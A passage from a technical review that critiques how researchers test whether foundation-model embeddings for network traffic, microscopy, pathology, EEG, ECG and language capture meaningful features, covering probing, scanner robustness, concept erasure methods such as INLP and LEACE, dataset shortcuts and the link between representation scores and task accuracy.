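Each probe had about 200 flows, and the embeddings have between 192 and 1,024 dimensions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points in any way, unless the points happen to line up. If 160 flows are used for training, a probe on any of the four models in the 2025 study could fit even random labels perfectly, so scores on the training flows would be meaningless. Most of the published scores are far below 1, so they presumably come from held-out flows.

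Held-out scores are unbiased but imprecise. With 40 test flows, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the difference between netFound's 0.60 and 0.65 on congestion control is well within sampling error. A probe can also easily miss a weak signal because there are so many ways to fit 160 flows, so YaTC's 0.24 on cross-traffic does not show that the signal is absent. Generating more flows would address both problems, and it is unusually simple here because an emulator can produce thousands per condition.

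#### Sessions mistaken for conditions

If the team recorded all the baseline flows on Monday and all the CoDel flows on Tuesday, a probe could separate them using anything that changed between the two days, such as server load, a software update or the mix of video streams and speed tests.

The revised *netFound* reports a clear case of this in Crossmarket, the dataset of Android applications. An optional part of the packet header contained timestamps unique to each application. Fine-tuned YaTC placed the right application among its top ten guesses 99.7% of the time with the timestamps present, but 63.5% of the time after Beltiukov and colleagues removed that part of the header. ET-BERT's top-ten accuracy fell from 99.8% to 32.8%, which suggests that its data preparation keeps part of the header, although the model supposedly ignores headers. netFound's result did not change, because it never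 reads that field. Timestamps therefore cannot explain the revised netFound's scores on the emulated flows, though other differences between recording sessions could.

Researchers can test for differences between sessions by recording the baseline condition twice, in separate sessions, and training a probe to tell the two recordings apart. The probe should do no better than chance. They can also alternate between conditions during recording and hold out whole sessions for testing. Randomly dividing a single session in half is not enough, because both halves share whatever was peculiar to that session.

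#### Emulators that differ from real networks

NetReplica uses real protocol software but replays recorded cross-traffic. Most senders slow down when a real link becomes congested, but replayed packets keep their recorded timing no matter how many the queue drops. The difference between CoDel and FIFO in the emulator may therefore not match the difference on a real link. An encoder could also separate the conditions perfectly in the emulator by relying on a regularity that real traffic lacks.

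Checks on artificial traffic often miss such problems. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that researchers often evaluate synthetic traffic by comparing its statistics with data from the distribution used to train the generator. A generator can pass that test and still respond wrongly to a new queue policy. Setting up a few of the same conditions on physical equipment is a better check. *Bridging the Gap Between Simulated and Real Network Data Using Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a testbed that collects real samples with up to eight routers and traffic generators, though it yielded far fewer scenarios than simulation did. A small real dataset would be enough for the encoder test, because researchers could train the probe on emulated flows and test it on real ones.

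### From known conditions to new ones

A probe that separates FIFO from CoDel under BBR may fail when the sender uses Cubic. Beltiukov and colleagues ran one test related to this. If each setting shifts the average embedding by a fixed amount, then the average for the dataset with all three changes should be

E_all ≈ E_congestion + E_queue + E_cross − 2E_baseline.

The predicted vector was not closest in cosine to the true combined average in any of the four models. For netFound, the cosine was 0.960 with the combined average and 0.962 with the CoDel one. When distance was measured as the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, netFound's prediction was closest to the combined average (125.9, against 129.7 for CoDel). Beltiukov and colleagues see this as a sign that netFound represents the conditions correctly to some extent, but both gaps are too small to support a conclusion.

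The effect of changing the queue discipline should depend on the sender's congestion control algorithm. Cubic tends to fill a queue and BBR is designed to keep it short, so replacing FIFO with CoDel should matter more when the sender uses Cubic. An accurate representation of the traffic might therefore fail a test that requires the effects of the two changes to be additive.

The five datasets would support a better test. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish FIFO from CoDel using the baseline and queue-management datasets, then apply it unchanged to the other three. The probe should label the congestion-control and cross-traffic datasets as FIFO and the combined dataset as CoDel.

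#### Two drugs and one cell line

*SVC-Probe* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with microscope images of breast cancer cells. Some cells were untreated, and others received one of two drugs, either paclitaxel, which stabilizes the cell's internal scaffolding, or vorinostat, which affects how the cell packs its DNA. Fluorescent labels marked 462 proteins, with a median of about nine cells per protein per condition. A frozen encoder, SubCell, turned each cell's image into 1,536 numbers.

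A classifier identified the condition from these embeddings with 98.6% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then gave a small network the harder task of predicting, for each protein, the average embedding of the treated cells from the average embedding of the untreated cells and a learned code of 16 numbers for the drug. They scored the predictions by cosine similarity to the true average, first on new proteins with familiar drugs and then with one drug left out of training.

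| Prediction | Familiar drugs | Drug left out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network | 0.944 | 0.30 |
| The drug changes nothing | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| The drug shifts every protein by the same amount | 0.921 | 0.914 |
| Regression on simple image statistics | 0.912 | −0.049 |

The second row, which assumes that the drug does nothing, is the better reference point for the network's scores. That assumption already gives a cosine of 0.914, so on familiar drugs the network, at 0.944, reduced the error (1 minus the cosine) only from 0.086 to 0.056, or by about a third. On an unfamiliar drug, the network scored 0.30, and its error was eight times that of assuming no change.

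This is weak evidence that the embeddings lack structure that would transfer. With one of the two drugs left out, the network trained on a single drug and had no data from which to learn the 16-number code for the other. The dataset's creators also chose the two drugs because they act on different parts of the cell, so the effects of paclitaxel are little help in predicting those of vorinostat. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a stress test on two drugs and not a general benchmark. Leaving out one of several drugs that work in the same way would be a fairer test of the encoder. *On the role of drug representations in single-cell perturbation modeling*, which uses data on about 350 drugs and 50 cell lines, notes that in models of gene activity, too, poor predictions could come from how a model represents the drug, how it represents the cell, or how it combines the two.

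The 98.6% result does not settle much either, since recognizing a condition and predicting its effects are different tasks. A direct test of transfer would be to train a classifier to distinguish untreated cells from cells given one drug, then see whether it also recognizes cells given another drug.

Chen and colleagues measured how much each protein's nearest neighbours in the embedding space changed under drug treatment, and found that this turnover correlated with the network's prediction errors. In their most useful control, they randomly split the untreated cells into two groups 200 times and compared the groups as if one had received a drug. The correlation was 0.213, about as large as with the real drugs, so the raw correlation was not evidence of a drug effect. After they subtracted the turnover found in the random splits, a correlation of −0.186 remained for vorinostat and almost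 none for paclitaxel. The correction is rough because each half-group has only four or five cells per protein, which makes its averages noisier than those of the full groups.

### The same slide on five scanners

Some changes in conditions should ideally leave an embedding unchanged. A tumour is the same whichever scanner images it, so a pathology model's embedding of it should ideally stay the same too. Ndubuisi found that scanner resolution correlated with the main axes of patient embeddings, but the scans came from different patients on different machines, so the patients may also have differed. Rescanning the same slides on another machine rules out patient differences and provides the paired inputs that most changes of condition lack.

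Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, on five scanners. They embedded the resulting 1,920 images with 14 frozen encoders, 13 of them trained on pathology images. They measured how far each slide's embedding moved between scanners, whether the distances between slides stayed in proportion, and whether each slide kept the same neighbours. The embeddings from most encoders strongly reflected the scanner used, which distorted both the overall arrangement of slides and their local neighbourhoods. No encoder was reliably robust, and models that were larger, newer or trained on more data were not consistently better.

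The team also trained classifiers on a separate public collection to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers, and applied them to all five sets of scans. The AUC mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks the patients. If a scanner adds 1 to every patient's log-odds, the AUC stays the same, but a patient with a predicted probability of 0.40 now has one of 0.64 and crosses a decision threshold of 0.5. The classifiers were trained on slides from other hospitals, which could also affect their calibration, but differences between five scans of the same slide can only come from the scanning.

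As with direct edits, researchers can use the distance between unrelated inputs as the scale, dividing the average distance between scans of the same slide on different scanners by the average distance between different slides on the same scanner. Two of the five scanners were separate units of the same model, and their tiles look indistinguishable. The ratio for that pair estimates how far rescanning alone moves a representation. It is a fair standard for the other pairs, since no encoder can be expected to reach 0.

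Small changes in the representation between scanners are not enough to show that an encoder is useful, because an encoder that captured little about the tissue would also be little affected by the scanner. In Thiringer and colleagues' results, models trained on images paired with text seemed least affected by the scanner, but they were not among the best at predicting grade and biomarkers.

A matching test can check both whether an encoder is robust to scanner changes and whether it retains fine tissue detail. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners and aligned so the same spot can be found in each image. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) cuts each sample into 16 tiles and uses an encoder to search for a tile's counterpart from another scanner. The candidates include neighbouring tiles, which look almost the same. An encoder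 that is too sensitive to the scanner will pick a neighbour from the same scan as the original tile, and one that has discarded fine tissue detail cannot tell the neighbours apart.

The same approach is harder to apply to staining, the dyeing that makes tissue visible under a microscope. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains on the PLISM dataset, which combines 13 stains with seven scanners. Tiles from different scanners show the same slice of tissue only if they share a stain. A comparison across stains therefore includes real differences between one slice and the next, and needs a control that compares two slices with the same stain, scanned on the same machine.

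## Removing a feature inside the network to see whether it is used

Erasure tests whether a model's answers depend on a feature by removing that feature from the activations and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This is a more direct test than probing the activations or editing the input. For example, a sleep-staging model might encode the strength of the alpha rhythm but use other features to score every recording. A probe would find the alpha rhythm, and editing it in the recording would change the embedding, but neither result would show whether the model's answers depend on it.

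Research on language models showed why such a test is needed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Ravichander and others, from the same year, that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them.

### One erasure, step by step

1. Run the frozen encoder on the training inputs and record the activations h at one layer, along with the feature z.
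2. Compute c, which lists the covariance of z with each coordinate of h. Scale it to length 1 to get the direction u.
3. For each test input, replace h with

h′ = h − u uᵀ(h − μ),

where μ is the average training activation.

4. Run the remaining layers and the classifier head on h′, with their weights unchanged.
5. Subtract the new score from the original one. The difference is the drop in performance.
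6. Repeat with a control, such as a random direction in place of u.

The formula sets the component of every activation along u to its average value and does not change the other directions. No coordinate of h′ then has any covariance with z in the training data, so a linear regression can no longer predict the feature in that data. If a feature has several columns, such as its mean and maximum across electrodes, c becomes a matrix with one column for each, and the eraser removes all the directions they span.

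*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* uses this version, which is essentially the spectral attribute removal from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) with the average activation added back.

### Iterative projection and its side effects

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an earlier method that trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, removes the directions the classifier relies on, and trains a new classifier on what remains. INLP repeats this until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

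Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the final layer of BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
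| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a model can encode a feature without using it. Probes found phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing the boundaries did not harm the model's performance. This result covers only the final layer, and an earlier layer may already have used the boundaries. The first row is much weaker evidence that a feature is used, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance, but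 six properties are too few to establish that.

INLP removes so many directions that it is hard to tell which of them caused the damage. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 types. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and left some of the information behind, while LEACE erased all the linearly readable information by removing 17. The choice of method also changed where erasure had its largest effect, which was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE. They cite Kumar and others (2022), who showed mathematically and in experiments that INLP damages useful parts of an embedding unrelated to the erased concept.

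### LEACE and the simplified eraser

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that any affine transformation can make while bringing the covariance with the feature to zero. For a single numerical feature, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − c ẑ / Var(ẑ), with ẑ = cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and ẑ is the best linear prediction of the feature, measured from its mean. LEACE subtracts only the part of the activation that varies with this prediction, whereas the simplified eraser subtracts everything that lies along c.

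Suppose a traffic model's activation has two coordinates, (duration + size, size), where duration and packet size are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 9. The task depends only on size, which the classifier reads only from the first coordinate. Duration has no covariance with the second coordinate, so c points along the first. The simplified eraser sets the first coordinate to its average, so the classifier gives every flow the same answer. LEACE subtracts only duration, which is noise for this task, and leaves (size, size), so the classifier does slightly better than before. A researcher using the simplified eraser would wrongly conclude that the task depends heavily on duration.

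The EEG study acknowledges that its eraser is an approximation and says the two methods generally remove different subspaces. In fact, if neither method discards any directions, both subtract a vector in the span of c. They differ in how much they subtract, which is enough to cause the error in the example.

Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of exaggeration by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte both before erasure and after random erasure. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with spectral attribute removal. Across the seven models, spectral attribute removal increased the loss by 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE did. The exaggeration may be smaller in the EEG study, which edits one layer at a time and adds the average activation back.

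### What the EEG study counts as used

The EEG study erased a feature only if it had passed the probing test, as it had in 847 of the 945 combinations of model, task and feature. It erased each feature at the layer where a probe had predicted it best. The study classified 648 combinations (68.6% of all 945) as used and 199 (21.1%) as encoded only. By this classification, all three models use 50 of the 63 features on at least two tasks.

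A feature counts as used if it meets four conditions:

- It counted as encoded on the validation data.
- The drop in the test score has a 95% bootstrap interval entirely above zero.
- The drop remains significant after a correction for testing 63 features on the same model and task.
- The drop is larger than the drop from removing a random subspace.

The study also ran erasers fitted to shuffled feature values and to random noise, and it trained a new probe on the erased activations to check that the feature was gone. It reports the results of these checks but does not require a feature to pass them, although one appendix lists the new probe among the requirements.

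#### A random control that is easy to beat

The random subspace has one dimension for each column of the feature, usually six. The real eraser may remove fewer directions than this but never more, so the difference, if anything, makes the control slightly harder to beat.

A more serious weakness is that any positive difference from the random control is enough. If erasing a feature did no more harm than erasing random directions, its performance drop would still exceed that of one random draw about half the time. The significance tests don't rule this out, because they compare the drop with zero, and almost any change to a network's activations lowers its performance. The study also computed bootstrap differences from the random control, so requiring those to be significant would take no new experiments.

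The random directions also hold much less of the activations' variance. A feature's covariance with each principal axis is its correlation with that axis times the axis's standard deviation, so c gives more weight to the axes that vary most. For example, if two axes have variances of 100 and 1, and a feature has correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 with them, the simplified eraser removes more than 80% of the total variance, even though the feature correlates more strongly with the low-variance axis. LEACE removes about 6%. Six random directions out of 200 hold 3% of the variance on average. A fair control for the EEG eraser would therefore match the variance it removes as well as the number of directions.

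#### Intervals that treat segments as independent

The bootstrap resamples recording segments, but segments from one patient resemble one another. If each patient contributes 100 segments, and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is about 3.3 times the one calculated assuming independence (√(1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 3.3). The intervals therefore show that a drop is stable for the patients tested, but not that it would recur in others. Resampling whole patients would account for the correlation and for variation between patients.

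With 128 resamples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/129, or about 0.008. Under the study's correction for 63 tests, at least ten features must reach that value for any to pass. For CSBrain on stress detection, the study counts six features as used. If it applied the correction as described, at least four others passed the significance test but failed to beat the random control.

### When erasing a feature erases the answer

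A feature can count as used because it correlates with the label, even if the network never computed it. Suppose the only useful number in an activation is s, the model's evidence for a seizure, and the kurtosis of the signal (how heavy its tails are) has a correlation of 0.3 with s. A probe can predict kurtosis from s with an R² of 0.09, which is above the study's threshold of 0.04 for an encoded feature. Only s covaries with kurtosis, so the eraser removes s, and the model can no longer detect seizures. LEACE would also remove s, because the covariance reaches zero only when all of s is gone.

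Two results fit this explanation. LaBraM counts as using all 63 features for seizure detection, and the median drop in each of the six families is between 0.021 and 0.030. If the model relied on these features separately, erasing them would probably have more varied effects. In the seizure-type task, six features from three families tie for the largest drop, 0.529, which the study calls metric saturation. This drop lowers LaBraM's score from 0.700 to about 0.17, roughly what a classifier would score by giving every segment the same answer if there were three equally common classes. The network's output has probably collapsed to a single answer in all six cases, so these drops cannot show which of the six features matters most.

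Correlated features cause a similar problem. If a model uses only the signal's overall amplitude, and each band's energy has a correlation of 0.9 with amplitude, perfectly erasing one band's energy leaves just 19% of the variance in amplitude. All five bands could then count as used. The study checks for near-duplicate features, but this check does not change which features count as used.

The way the study applies the eraser may cause further damage. The study estimates the directions to erase from activations averaged over electrodes and time, but the network's later layers receive a separate vector for each electrode and moment. The paper does not explain how it edits these vectors. If it applies the same projection to each one, it also removes all variation along those directions within a recording, including variation unrelated to the feature.

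Some of these problems have partial remedies. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that removes the activations' covariance with the feature while preserving their covariance with the task label. This is impossible in the kurtosis example, where a single direction carries both the feature and the label, but it could work in an embedding with many informative directions. For correlated features, researchers could erase overall amplitude, then test whether also erasing alpha energy lowers the score further. A further drop would be better evidence that the model uses alpha energy itself.

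### Why "encoded only" does not mean unused

Erasure can also miss features that a model does use. Linear erasers remove only what a linear predictor can find, but the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Suppose an activation is always 0 in healthy patients, while in patients with some condition it is −1 in nine cases out of ten and 9 in the tenth. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but a later layer could still separate the groups by checking whether the value is 0. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the averages are equal. In this example, ranking patients by the activation puts a healthy patient above one with the condition 90% of the time.

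Networks can recover an erased feature. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still predicted them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than normal. After erasure from the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. BERT could see the word itself in these runs. When they hid the word, BERT recovered less after erasure from the early layers.

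The EEG study edits only one layer, often in the lower or middle part of the network, so later layers could rebuild the feature. The model may therefore use the feature in some of the study's 199 "encoded only" combinations. Belrose and colleagues address this by erasing the feature at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that already reflect the earlier erasures. They leave open whether a network could still carry the feature in an entirely nonlinear form.

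### How much of the model's performance the used features explain

The EEG study also tests whether the used features are sufficient for the task. It trains a logistic regression on their values and computes the closure ratio:

closure = (used features − random features) / (EEG model − random features),

where each term is a test score. The random features are noise with the same number of columns. A ratio of 1 means that the simple classifier matches the EEG model. For CSBrain on depression, the scores are 0.984 for the used features, 0.477 for noise and 0.998 for the model, which gives 0.97. The average over all 15 combinations of model and task is 0.793.

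A classifier trained on noise performs near chance, so any informative set of features will have a high ratio. The study includes a better benchmark, a classifier trained only on the energies of the five frequency bands, but doesn't use it in the formula. This classifier scores higher than the used features for all three models on seizure detection (0.881 against 0.817 for CSBrain) and on seizure types (0.693 against 0.618). The table applies the closure formula to both sets of features, using the study's published scores averaged over the three models.

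| Task | Used features | Band energies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sleep stages | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Seizure detection | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Seizure types | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Stress | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Five standard features recover slightly more of the models' advantage than the features selected by erasure, which do clearly better only in sleep staging. The 79.3% figure fairly describes how well familiar EEG measurements can do these tasks, but it is not good evidence that erasure identified the measurements the models rely on.

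As a control for the choice of features, the study replaces the used features with the same number chosen at random from the list. It reports that this lowers closure by 0.05 to 0.15 for every combination of model and task. That cannot be right for LaBraM on seizure detection, where all 63 features count as used, so a random selection of 63 is the same set. A different appendix describes the control as random noise instead. If the reported range is roughly correct for the other combinations, most of the closure comes from having many EEG features rather than the right ones.

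Two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways, so high closure would not prove that a model uses the features. Comparing the mistakes that the logistic regression and the EEG model make on individual segments would be more informative. If both misclassified the same segments much more often than expected from their overall accuracies, they would be more likely to rely on similar information.

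### Removing one unit from an ECG model

In July 2026, Duan and colleagues tried a narrower intervention on CSFM, the ECG model they had decomposed into 8,192 atoms with a sparse autoencoder. They trained linear predictors on the model's final-layer embeddings for four targets: left bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction), a wide QRS complex (slow activation of the ventricles), age, and death within a year. For each target, they found the atom that contributed most to the predictor's output, gradually reduced its activity to zero, and converted the result back into an embedding. They did this for 80 ECGs that the predictor had confidently classified as positive.

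Removing the atom lowered the log-odds by 0.62 for bundle branch block, 0.40 for a wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death. Removing a random atom with similar activity, or an atom for atrial fibrillation, left the output unchanged. Duan and colleagues conclude that a single atom selectively controls its target.

Much of this result follows from how Duan and colleagues chose the atoms. If an atom has activity a and direction d, and the linear predictor has weights w, removing the atom changes the log-odds by exactly −a(w·d). They used a(w·d) to pick the atom that contributed most. The output also has to fall steadily as the activity decreases, because every step is linear. They chose the atrial fibrillation atom to be orthogonal to the target's predictor, so removing it could not change the output much.

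The effects are also modest. A drop of 0.62 in the log-odds takes a predicted probability of 0.95 to 0.91, which would rarely change a diagnosis. The researchers make the edit at the final layer, so it tests a predictor they trained themselves and involves no later layers of CSFM.

A stronger test would choose each atom by how well it matches the diagnosis in separate training recordings, remove it at a middle layer, and then run the rest of CSFM. It would also measure the effect on the other diagnoses. The published controls show that removing other atoms does not affect the target prediction, but removing a selective atom must also leave the other predictions unchanged.

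## How these tests compare with downstream task accuracy

Erasure measures how a feature affects a model's accuracy on a labelled task. That accuracy is also the usual measure of the whole model, and an operator can act on it more easily than on a CKA of 0.15. But accuracy depends on many things besides the pretrained encoder, and it does not show why the model's answers are right.

### Frozen and fine-tuned scores

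A traffic classifier's score depends on the pretrained encoder, the classifier added to it, any fine-tuning and the labelled dataset. In the revised *netFound*, Beltiukov and colleagues scored each model twice, first after training only the classifier with the encoder frozen, and then after training the encoder as well. The table gives their results on two datasets. ISCX-VPN has 17 classes of traffic and is scored by weighted F1. Crossmarket has 210 Android applications in this version and is scored by the share of flows for which the right application was among the model's top ten guesses.

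| Model | ISCX-VPN, frozen | ISCX-VPN, fine-tuned | Crossmarket, frozen | Crossmarket, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetMamba | 0.136 | 0.936 | 0.173 | 0.715 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 0.397 | 0.903 | 0.226 | 0.870 |
| YaTC | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.208 | 0.635 |
| TrafficFormer | 0.646 | 0.871 | 0.232 | 0.592 |
| ET-BERT | 0.668 | 0.865 | 0.186 | 0.328 |
| netFound-small | 0.751 | 0.892 | 0.380 | 0.473 |
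| netFound-base | 0.805 | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.607 |
| netFound-large | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.456 | 0.654 |

On ISCX-VPN, NetMamba is the worst of the eight models when frozen and the best after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the frozen and fine-tuned results is −0.10, so a model's frozen performance doesn't help predict how well it will do after fine-tuning.

Neither column isolates the effect of pretraining. NetMamba's architecture might have come close to 0.936 if trained from random weights on the same labelled flows, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline. The frozen scores also depend partly on the classifiers, because each model kept its own classifier design. Decorrelating NetMamba's embeddings raised a linear classifier's F1 on Crossmarket by 0.35, so NetMamba's frozen scores may also be low because its classifier trained slowly.

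Researchers could separate these effects by training each model four times, with pretrained and random weights, each frozen and fine-tuned. For an operator who plans to fine-tune, the benefit of pretraining is

gain = score(pretrained, fine-tuned) − score(random, fine-tuned).

If NetMamba reached 0.90 from random weights, pretraining would have added only 0.036, despite the jump from 0.136 to 0.936.

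Some published figures and claims should also be treated with caution. YaTC's frozen and fine-tuned scores match to four decimal places on ISCX-VPN and on a 20-class task. Training all the weights would rarely leave a score unchanged, so one score in each pair may be an error. Beltiukov and colleagues say that the gap between netFound's frozen and fine-tuned scores narrows as the model grows. This holds on two tasks, but on Crossmarket the gap widens from 0.092 for the small version to 0.198 for the large one.

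In their own results, the fine-tuned netFound ties for first on one of five tasks, comes within 0.0001 of first on another and trails on the other three, yet they also call it the top performer across all the benchmarks. They point out that some rivals saw benchmark data during pretraining, but for Crossmarket they name only NetMamba, and the best fine-tuned model there is Pcap-Encoder.

### Shortcuts in the dataset

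The Crossmarket scores above come from the corrected dataset, which omits the header timestamps that revealed each application. The next table shows fine-tuned accuracy before and after that correction. It also shows F1 for detecting Heartbleed attacks in CIC-IDS2017 before and after Beltiukov and colleagues removed the shortcut from that dataset.

| Model | Crossmarket, original | Crossmarket, corrected | Heartbleed, original | Heartbleed, corrected |
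|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 99.8 | 32.8 | 99.99 | 0.00 |
| YaTC | 99.7 | 63.5 | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 97.2 | 87.0 | 99.99 | 0.00 |
| netFound-large | 65.4 | 65.4 | 99.98 | 99.98 |

netFound-large ranks last by more than 30 points on the original Crossmarket data but second on the corrected data. Its input design protects it from the shortcut in the original data, but not necessarily from other shortcuts.

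An overall score can also stay high when a model fails almost completely on a rare class. After fine-tuning, YaTC has a weighted F1 of 0.9999 on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset Beltiukov and colleagues say they had corrected, but its F1 for Heartbleed on corrected data is close to zero. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its number of flows, so missing every example of a very rare attack hardly lowers it. A security team would need the score for each class to detect such a failure.

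The representation tests in the 2025 traffic study would probably have missed the timestamps too, because the expert features do not measure them and none of the six edits changed them. Editing the timestamps would have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to suspect them first. Testing on traffic from another recording session does not require anyone to suspect the timestamps, because timestamps that identify an application in one session should be useless in the next.

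### Good predictions without the underlying law

Even on a sound dataset, a model can predict well without having learned what a scientist would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer to predict the positions of planets in solar systems simulated under Newton's laws. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

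They then fine-tuned it on a small dataset to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that described the predictions, the result did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the set of solar systems they used.

To make the test general, Vafa and colleagues train a model on many small artificial datasets and examine how it extrapolates from each. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on some examples and check its answers on others. They use two scores:

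R-IB = P(same answer | same board), and D-IB = P(different answers | different boards).

A model that gives every input the same answer has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. Because the labels are random, even a model that followed the board perfectly would have a D-IB of only about 0.5. The trained Othello models tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the board itself.

The orbit test measures how well the model's output for one input predicts its output for another across many artificial datasets, and compares the result with that of an oracle given the true physical state. The transformer showed little tendency to extrapolate the way the oracle did.

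These experiments measure behaviour after further training and do not examine activations. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach because internal mechanisms are hard to interpret and may not determine how a model handles new data. Success at predicting orbits did not carry over to a closely related task, but the results do not show whether a linear probe could read the force from the frozen model.

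Some of the error in the force predictions may also have been unavoidable. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on that mass. The planet's positions alone may therefore contain too little information about its mass to predict the force. Training the model to predict acceleration instead, which does not depend on the planet's mass, would test this explanation.

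A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), accepts the finding and examines its cause. Its subtitle points to inductive biases, the assumptions that make a model more likely to learn some patterns than others. The paper also warns that "world model" is often vaguely defined, which is a reason to study cases like this one, where the correct law is known.

### Identical outputs from different networks

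*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce exactly the same outputs. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows its complete behaviour, and the activity of each internal unit can also be displayed as a picture.

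Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment that evolved pictures without a fixed target. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train another network to draw the same skull. The evolved network had largely separate, reusable parts for different aspects of the picture. The trained network split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated aspects together, which Kumar and colleagues call a "fractured entangled representation".

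Two networks can produce identical pictures even if one computes an eye once and mirrors it while the other computes the left and right eyes separately. Changing one weight can then enlarge both eyes in the first network but only one in the second. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the pictures from the evolved networks changed in much more meaningful ways.

No score based on outputs could distinguish the two skull networks, because they produce the same output for every possible input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still respond differently to interventions. The difference has no practical effect for someone who uses a network unchanged, but it could matter to someone who fine-tunes the network, since training changes the weights.

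Kumar and colleagues expect some readers to question whether the difference matters. They describe their work as a position paper in a toy domain and do not claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. They hypothesize that large models have the same problem and generalize or learn less well as a result, but their experiment does not test this.

### Whether representation scores predict accuracy

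Task scores can mislead, but representation scores may not be a safer guide to which model will be useful. Of netFound's three sizes, the small one has a higher average CKA with expert features than the large one (0.102 against 0.094) but a lower frozen score on ISCX-VPN (0.751 against 0.810).

This counterexample is weak, though. Nearly all of the difference in CKA comes from MAWI, a dataset for which Beltiukov and colleagues report no task score. On Crossmarket, the two versions have CKA values of 0.154 and 0.155. The small version also has half as many embedding dimensions, which tends to raise CKA.

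Comparing all eight models on the same dataset is more informative. The table gives rank correlations, calculated from the published figures, for the two datasets that have both CKA and task scores.

| Dataset | CKA and frozen score | CKA and fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|
| Crossmarket | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

CKA ranks the models almost exactly as frozen accuracy does, but is nearly unrelated to accuracy after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that CKA gives more weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and a classifier trained for a limited time also learns fastest along those directions. Fine-tuning, however, can change those directions. With only eight models, three of them versions of netFound, the exact values are uncertain. The fine-tuned ranking on CIC-IDS2017 also means little, because six of the eight score above 0.999.

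#### Separation by diagnosis

*Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar association for six versions of four ECG models. It trains small classifiers on the frozen embeddings to detect atrial fibrillation and conduction disturbances. It also measures how well the embeddings separate recordings by diagnosis, partly by comparing each recording's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours.

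The paper says better separation is "consistently associated" with better performance but reports no correlation coefficient. Its scores for datasets of 500 to 2,499 recordings imply rank correlations of about 0.96 for atrial fibrillation and 0.89 for conduction disturbances.

The association is close to circular, however. If most of a recording's neighbours share its diagnosis, a classifier that copies the neighbours' majority label will usually be right, so separation by label is almost a task score and requires the same labels. The best model, ECGFounder, was also pretrained to predict diagnoses. The result doesn't show that matching independently defined expert features predicts accuracy.

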